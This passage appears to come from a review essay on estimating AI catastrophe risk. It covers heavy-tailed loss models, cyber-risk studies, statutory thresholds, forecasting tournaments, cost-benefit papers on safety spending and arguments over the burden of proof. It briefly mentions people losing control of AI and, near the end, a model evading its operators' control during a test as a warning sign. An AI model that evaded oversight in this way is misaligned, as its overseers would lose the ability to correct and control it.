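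A more basic problem is that these curves describe how unsure experts are about the average damage, not how much the damage varies from one attack to the next. Murray and colleagues say their method therefore probably underestimates the total risk when damage has a fat tail, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

A correct average would already account for extreme losses, but experts who rely on past losses will probably underestimate it, because most short records of heavy-tailed losses don't include a very large one.

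The distinction between expected and actual loss also affects what the results mean. Suppose everyone knows that a kind of attack has a 1-in-500 chance each year of costing $1 trillion and otherwise costs nothing. The expected loss is $2 billion a year. A simulation of beliefs about the expected loss would give a 100% chance that it exceeds $1 billion, but the actual loss would exceed $1 billion in only 0.2% of years. An official who confused the two would prepare for a steady annual loss instead of a rare disaster.

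Multiplying the factors' averages also gives too low an estimate when the factors rise together. Suppose attackers are equally likely to make 100 attempts with a 1% success rate or 1,000 attempts with a 10% success rate. The expected number of successes is 50.5, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives about 30. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a higher chance of success could attract more attackers and that their models do not yet include this link.

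### The cyber models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. To measure the effect of AI, they asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated this for ransomware against small businesses, and a language model playing five experts estimated it for the other eight kinds of attack.

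The human experts' estimates of total yearly loss had a long upper tail. When attackers used AI, the mean was above the 75th percentile, so more than three quarters of the simulated values were below it. The tail also became heavier as the assumed AI system became more capable. This is reasonable because nobody has yet seen these abilities in use, but it makes the average loss harder to estimate for more dangerous systems.

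The language model's tail showed no such pattern. On the ransomware case, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as damage and the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The gap in quantities matters more than the close agreement on probabilities, because damage has no upper limit like the 100% limit on a probability. If the language model made similar errors elsewhere, the other eight models also underestimate the tail.

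A missing tail can even make AI look helpful to defenders. In two cases, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated loss fell when attackers used current AI. The explanations generated by the language model were partly practical, such as AI tools misleading skilled attackers, but its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates without AI. In the PERT example above, lowering the ceiling from $100 million to $10 million reduces the mean from $18 million to about $3 million, although the most likely value stays at $2 million. Some of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from how the language model's ranges represented uncertainty.

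To test whether expert reviewers notice bad numbers, the researchers altered three of twelve probabilities in one model and rewrote the reasons to match. The reviewer, who knew that some values might be false, objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it does not show that a reviewer would notice if the average damage were ten times too low.

In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues suggest telling decision makers the chance that harm exceeds a stated amount. Analysts could still multiply factors to estimate the number of successful attacks, but use a power law for the damage from each. Suppose 100 attacks succeed each year and each costs at least $1 million. The chance that at least one costs more than $10 billion is about 10% if α is 0.74, but only 0.06% if α is 1.3. The result is still uncertain, but readers can see which assumption about the tail produced it.

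### Putting prices on scenarios

Both of these approaches can overlook disasters that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how often each would happen and how much it would cost. The groups would repeat this many times and add up the results.

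The proposal has a precedent in the United States terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. This shows that insurers can estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. However, the programme asks them mainly for losses, while dark speculation also requires probabilities.

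Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each new story moves a catastrophe from the third group to the second. A catastrophe with yearly rate λ and average loss ξ adds λξ to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who does not speculate notices it with probability π, so they leave out (1 − π)λξ on average. For example, if a catastrophe has a yearly rate of 1 in 1,000 and an average loss of $50 billion, an analyst with a 20% chance of noticing it would leave out an average of $40 million a year.

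This calculation requires ξ to be finite. Carpenter and colleagues assume that it is, and also that the moments of the loss come from a moment-generating function. A moment is the average of a power of the loss. The first moment is the mean, and the second is the average squared loss, which is needed for the variance. The moment-generating function of a loss Z is

M(s) = E[e^(sZ)],

and its first and second derivatives at s = 0 are the first and second moments. The standard definition requires M(s) to be finite for all s close enough to zero, on both sides. For a Pareto loss with minimum m,

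M(s) = ∫ e^(sz) α m^α z^(−α−1) dz, from m to infinity.

For any positive s, e^(sz) eventually grows faster than any power of z, so the integral is infinite no matter how large α is. The dismal theorem produces an infinity in the same way. Under the standard definition, the assumption therefore excludes every power law without a ceiling, even one with a finite mean and variance.

The model can cover some power laws if it is read as using only the averages of e^(−tZ) for positive t, which are finite for any loss. This reading is possible because the model treats losses as negative changes in value. Near t = 0, these averages still give whichever moments are finite. The formula for the omitted expected loss then works when α is above 1, and the paper's results about variance work when α is above 2. The published values of α for cyber losses, 0.6 to 0.7, are too low for either.

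Carpenter and colleagues say that their framework can handle distributions with "massive extrema". This is true of Lévy processes, the wider mathematical family they use, which can include jumps of power-law size. The version in their proofs can handle such extremes only if the losses have a ceiling.

If the loss has a ceiling, all its moments are finite, but they depend on where the ceiling is. For a loss of at least $1 billion with α = 0.7, raising the ceiling from $1 trillion to $100 trillion increases the average loss from $16 billion to $71 billion and multiplies the average squared loss by about 400. The paper's rule for deciding whether to write another story uses both averages, so the value of further speculation also depends on the ceiling.

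The model also assumes that underwriters' errors average out to zero. That is plausible if underwriters are wrong by a few billion dollars in either direction, but less so if they are unsure of the order of magnitude. An underwriter who is equally likely to guess ten times too high or ten times too low will, on average, guess about five times the true loss.

A detailed story can still help, because a specific disaster, such as a caesium bomb in Atlanta, has a much narrower range of possible losses than "terrorism" does. The heavy tail then depends on how many stories there are of each size and how likely they are, so writers could produce some for every order of magnitude. But underwriters would have to decide what each story represents. A bombing on one particular street corner at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so if they price only that exact event, the total will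 be far too low. If they price every similar attack instead, they may count the same disasters twice when two stories are alike.

Separating the writers from the underwriters should help prevent the opposite error of taking a frightening story too seriously. The underwriters can give the story a very low probability, or they may exaggerate the danger, which Carpenter and colleagues also model. Their paper is a theoretical proposal, so it provides no evidence yet about which of these is more common. A long list of stories the underwriters have assessed could also create false confidence, because the worst disasters may be ones nobody has imagined.

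### Single thresholds

Laws, company policies and forecasting questions often use one threshold to define a catastrophe. California's SB 53 covers risks that a frontier AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in certain ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

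Company frameworks mostly set limits on what a model can do in tests. Murray and colleagues object that such limits do not measure risk, which also depends on attackers, targets and defences. Some frameworks also describe the harm they are meant to prevent. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

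The table compares these thresholds with those in the Delphi study and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting project from 2022. The last column gives each financial threshold divided by the matching number of people.

| Source | People harmed | Financial loss | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
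| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | at least 100 killed or seriously injured | at least $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | roughly $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million killed | more than $100 billion | $100,000 |
| 2022 tournament | about 800 million killed | none | none |

The smallest and largest death tolls in the table differ by a factor of 16 million, so a 10% chance of "catastrophe" means little unless the term is defined. The definitions also differ in the financial loss they equate with one death, shown in the last column. It is $100,000 in the Delphi study and $20 million in SB 53. A disaster can therefore meet the study's financial threshold while killing far fewer than a million people, which is another reason not to read the 21.5% as a chance of mass death.

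A single threshold works well when the harm has a natural limit. Murray and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that failures that prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours. The rule does not need to distinguish between sizes of disaster, because an airliner carries at most a few hundred people. For AI, a threshold of 50 deaths could cover very different dangers. If death tolls follow a Pareto distribution from 50 to 8 billion, the average is 150 when α is 1.5 and about 143,000 when α is 0.6.

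Leaving out how far the harm could exceed the threshold is not a serious defect in a law that only sets which risks a developer must plan for or report, because a clear threshold is more useful there than an estimate of average harm. The omission becomes a problem when someone uses the chance of crossing the threshold to estimate how much harm to expect.

### The tail implied by two forecasts

If the same people forecast two sizes of catastrophe, their answers imply a tail index for the range between them. Suppose they give a probability P₁ to a toll of at least x₁ and a smaller probability P₂ to a toll of at least x₂. If a power law connects the two,

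α = log(P₁/P₂) / log(x₂/x₁).

Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated how likely AI was, by 2100, to kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and how likely it was to cause human extinction. They included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Extinction is about ten times the size of the smaller catastrophe, so α is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The table uses each group's median forecasts.

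| Group | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | AI causes extinction | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 0.60 |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 0.75 |

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups' estimates have similarly shaped tails. Both tail indices are below 1, so the larger death tolls in this range add more to expected deaths than the smaller ones. Extinction alone adds 240 million expected deaths for the experts and about 30 million for the superforecasters.

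These indices are rough. The median answers to two questions may come from different people, so their ratio may not match anyone's belief. Extinction is also the largest possible toll, and AI might cause it in ways that leave few survivors at any stage. A forecaster with such a scenario in mind would expect the toll to jump straight to its maximum, which a power law does not describe.

The same curve cannot extend far down to smaller disasters. With α = 0.60, the probability the experts assigned would reach 100% at about 24 million deaths, yet they surely did not think an AI disaster of that size was certain. Their curve must therefore be flatter below 800 million deaths. Even if they were certain of at least a million deaths, the index between 1 million and 800 million deaths could be at most 0.32.

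Combining forecasts from different groups is less reliable still. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments gave a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe with 800 million deaths by 2030. Combined with the Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, those figures give an α between 0.62 and 1.15, so the mean could be finite or infinite. But the forecasts come from different people using different definitions of harm, one of which includes money. A better survey would ask the same people for the chances of at least 1,000, 1 million and 1 billion deaths from AI by the same date. Their answers would give one α for the range from 1,000 to 1 million deaths and another for the range from 1 million to 1 billion. A higher α in the second range would show that they expect the tail to get thinner.

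## What can estimates of AI catastrophe justify in policy?

Economists have used rough estimates of AI risk to calculate how much to spend on safety, and some of the amounts are enormous. They depend on the chance of catastrophe, how much spending would reduce that chance, and how bad a life has to be before it is worth nothing. Critics reply that the chances are guesses and that governments should not base costly restrictions on them.

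### The price of a 1% risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when it faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

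The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which money may not be able to do. In Jones's model, AI has a chance δ₀ of killing everyone at the end of a period of T years. Spending a share s of GDP in each of those years lowers the chance to

δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(sT),

where φ is the part of the risk that money can remove at all, and ξ is the fraction of that part that one full year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Future generations count for nothing. The model then recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. When Jones drew the uncertain values at random 10 million times, the recommended share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was low or the spending did little.

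The 15.8% is inconsistent with the paper's own figures. Over ten years, it would cost each person about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000, to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a benefit worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model understates the cost of safety tenfold because it measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of consumption. With both in the same units, the best baseline budget is zero. Some spending becomes worthwhile if the risk is above about 2.4%, or if a year's GDP would remove more than about 81% of the removable risk instead of half.

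Jones's starting point, that people should be willing to pay a great deal to remove a 1% risk of death, still holds after this correction. Whether they should pay for a particular safety programme depends on how much of the risk it removes, which nobody has measured.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They calculate a risk of about 1.85% per decade from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for pandemics and 5% for nuclear war.

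They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of humanity, this reduction would save an average of 181,500 American lives. Valued at $7 million per life and discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. These are cautious values. With a more usual $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

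The package passes the cautious test if it lowers the risk by at least 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley put the reduction at 0.1 points because they judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds like ours. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, spending the same $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's American output, would lower the risk by only 0.005 points, a twentieth of Shulman and Thornley's figure.

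Part of the gap may be real, since the first and cheapest precautions probably achieve more per dollar than later ones. That would support a modest programme, but not one costing several per cent of GDP. AI research and governance make up at most $10 billion of the package. Using the cautious values, that part pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

### Giving up consumption, or giving up AI

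Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study transformative AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. They imagine a planner acting for humanity who faces two risks of 1% each. The first is extinction as soon as AI takes over important decisions. The second is extinction 50 years later, if AI that was safe at first cannot correct its goals. They find that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to remove both risks.

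This result assumes logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. It holds for discount rates from 0.2% to 5% and for growth rates under AI from 5% to 40% a year. With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the planner would give up 25%.

These percentages are the most the planner would pay for complete safety, assuming AI then makes everyone rich. They are not research budgets, because the calculation does not include how well research works. Growiec and Prettner nevertheless conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". Spending could well be too low, but their conclusion also needs evidence that more money would remove a good part of the risk.

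They also calculate how much risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept to raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The answer depends on risk aversion (θ) and on the zero point, the level of consumption at which life is worth nothing. Their published results correspond to a zero point of about 1/47,000 of today's consumption, or roughly a dollar a year. The last column below repeats the calculation with a zero point of a hundredth of today's consumption. Both columns use a 3% discount rate.

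| Risk aversion θ | Acceptable risk, as published | Acceptable risk with the higher zero point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

When θ is 1.5, utility has an upper limit. With the published zero point, people today enjoy 99.5% of that limit, so faster growth can add almost nothing and almost no risk is acceptable. With the higher zero point, people have reached only 90% of the limit and have more to gain. Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1 and conclude that the planner would reject transformative AI unless it were almost completely safe. At θ = 1.5, that means a risk below 0.28% with the published zero point and below 6.2% with the higher one. The floor on consumption had a similar influence on Weitzman's results.

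### A harm of fixed size

In all three papers, most of the uncertainty is about the probability of catastrophe, and little or none is about its size. Jones assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone. Growiec and Prettner set welfare to zero at extinction and vary when it happens. Their welfare formula does not include the number of people, so a disaster that killed nine people in ten without changing the survivors' consumption would not count as a loss.

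Shulman and Thornley count every catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people as if it killed exactly 5 billion. This simplification has a limited effect because they value only the lives of people living at the time, so a catastrophe that killed all 9 billion would be at most 1.8 times as bad. Since this ceiling is known and close to the threshold, the far tail that makes other averages unstable hardly matters here. They leave out the harm from smaller catastrophes.

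Smaller catastrophes are easy to add to Jones's model, because each person in it cares only about their own chance of dying. A 1% chance of extinction is then as bad as a 10% chance of a disaster that kills one person in ten. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity. These forecasts imply a tail index of 0.60, which means that disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone kill 30% of people on average. Including these disasters raises a person's risk of death from 3% to 5.7%.

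If all of this risk fell within Jones's ten years and spending reduced the risk of disasters of every size equally, the best budget, with the units corrected, would rise from 2.7% of GDP to 9.8%. For the superforecasters, the same steps raise a person's risk from 0.38% to 0.88%, which is still too low to justify any spending at Jones's baseline effectiveness. Counting only extinction can therefore make the case for preventing AI catastrophe look much weaker than it is under the full forecasts.

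The far tail of possible harms matters more to anyone who also counts future generations. Shulman and Thornley avoid relying on future generations' interests because they think this would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would never accept such sacrifices.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using any of these forecasts in government. They consider three ways to justify a probability. Past cases can't provide one, because nothing like extinction by AI has happened. Theory can't either, because nobody has a reliable model of how people might lose control of AI. That leaves personal judgement, but in the 2022 tournament a high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one from the superforecasters.

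They contrast this with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. A similar record of small AI failures might help, but only if small and large failures have the same causes. In Wang's study of language-model errors, curves fitted to easy questions usually predicted too few severe errors on hard ones.

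A good record on other questions does not show that a forecaster is good at judging rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives an answer below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart with a standard scoring rule.

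Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. Someone who loses access to an openly released AI model because of a forecast is entitled to know where the forecast came from, and an expert's intuition is a poor justification. They therefore reject restrictions on AI development and favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

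Their criticism of the forecasts is convincing, but it does not show that the risk is low. They also say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay points out that this is itself a confident claim about a risk they say nobody can estimate.

Unreliable probabilities weaken the case for cheap measures less than the case for expensive ones. Spending $10 billion on AI research and governance, for example, breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. Someone who thinks the whole risk is one in a million should reject the spending if preventing such a catastrophe is its only benefit. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% should accept it if it removes at least 1.5% of that risk. People whose estimates differ by a factor of ten can still reach the same decision if they all fall on the same side of the break-even point. Such agreement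 is much less likely for a measure that would cost trillions.

### Who has to prove what?

The legal scholar John McGinnis argues against regulating AI's existential risk until regulators know more, because the benefits of AI are certain and substantial while experts do not agree that the danger exists. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden quote and reject this argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI. They would also keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible harms.

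The law that Druzin and colleagues cite supports some of their claims better than others. The Rio Declaration calls only for "cost-effective" measures. They point out that this means choosing the cheapest way to reach a goal, and does not require the benefits to exceed the costs. They are right, but this doesn't settle how much safety the goal should require. They admit that a general duty on developers to prove safety lacks sufficient international support, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read a similar reversal of the burden of proof into a treaty on a shared river.

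International law gives clearer support to governments that choose to act. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has held that a state may base health rules on the views of a respected minority of scientists. Courts have also enforced duties to investigate. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, ruled against Romania for failing to seriously assess an industrial risk and to inform the public.

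Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, while Druzin and colleagues place it on companies that want to sell it. With evidence this thin, neither side could meet the burden, so whichever side bears it loses. McGinnis's advice to wait would be sensible if we were sure to gain the missing knowledge before the harm occurred, but he would need a reason to expect that.

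Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, addressed the same problem in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He accepts that the risk involves Knightian uncertainty but would keep cost-benefit analysis because it offers a disciplined way to reckon with the size of the loss. This is a good defence of calculating what a policy would have to achieve to be worth its cost, but it does not justify calculations that need one correct probability as an input. Leigh cites Jones's spending figures without noting how much they depend on such inputs.

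Leigh also argues that uncertainty favours prevention when the harm is final, because nobody can learn from the mistake and try again. This argument, like Sunstein's argument from irreversibility, is weaker when delay itself causes deaths. Leigh warns that the official estimate of the risk may be too low, while Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons it may be too high, including that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI forecasters.

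### Slowing down together

A government that decides AI is advancing too fast still has to consider what other countries will do. Leigh describes human survival as a global public good. Each country pays for its own precautions, but every country benefits from them, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. He adds that companies profit from more capable AI, while much of the benefit of safety research goes to rivals and future generations. He would therefore change the mix of innovation rather than oppose innovation itself.

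Shulman and Thornley give an example of a measure that would be worthwhile for the United States only if other countries shared the cost. The measure would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious values, the United States would gain $646 billion, so other countries would have to pay at least $354 billion. If the catastrophe would kill 1 billion people instead of 5 billion, the American benefit would fall to $129 billion, and other countries would have to pay at least $871 billion.

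Uncertainty about the size of a catastrophe can be an even greater obstacle to an agreement to slow down. Suppose five countries are racing to build advanced AI. Each gains $1 trillion by racing but adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost every country the same amount.

| Average cost of the catastrophe to each country | Best choice for one country alone | Best choice for all five together |
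|---|---|---|
| Below $20 trillion | Race | Race |
| $20 trillion to $100 trillion | Race | Slow down |
| Above $100 trillion | Slow down | Slow down |

Only the middle row calls for a treaty, and it spans a factor of five. If the countries know the size of the harm only to within a factor of ten, they may not agree on which row applies. One government may refuse to sign because it thinks the danger is small, while another may see no need for a treaty because it expects everyone to slow down out of self-interest. If the harm has a heavy tail, the countries would first have to agree on its upper limit.

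The timing of a catastrophe matters as well as its size. With θ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would accept AI that was certain to cause extinction only if the extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the yearly risk instead kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never accept the AI. Slower growth would then reduce the danger in any given year. But growth can also pay for protection, and Leigh cites work by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner that includes both effects. The case for slowing down is therefore strongest when safety research can continue during the delay.

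### Measures that do not need the tail

Some precautions are worth their cost even if AI never causes a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures, which include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, cost a little under $32 billion a year. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad have a 1% chance of occurring each year, the measures pay for themselves by preventing one in five, or two in five if the chance is only 0.5%. Estimates of that annual chance are based on real pandemics, though the record is short. The equipment and monitoring would also help against a pathogen designed with AI.

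People on both sides can also support gathering better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor want tests of how AI performs in real work and a policy process that responds to new findings. Druzin and colleagues use existing law to derive duties to assess risks and share information. Leigh favours pre-release testing, monitoring and international transparency. Research that makes AI easier to control also has commercial value, because customers want products that follow instructions.

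Other measures are hard to justify without a substantial chance of extreme harm. A long halt to AI development would delay benefits for everyone. A ban on open models would burden people who may never have caused any harm. Spending several per cent of GDP on safety would require both a high risk and strong evidence that the money would reduce it. Shulman and Thornley also discuss underground colonies whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. These would do little for most people alive today, so the case for them depends almost entirely on the value of future generations.

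A government could also commit in advance to restrict AI if specified warning signs appeared, such as a model evading its operators' control during a test. This would impose little burden if the signs never appeared, and if they did, the government could cite them to justify the restriction. The rule would fail if the first clear sign was the catastrophe. Its supporters therefore need evidence that the first serious failures will be survivable.
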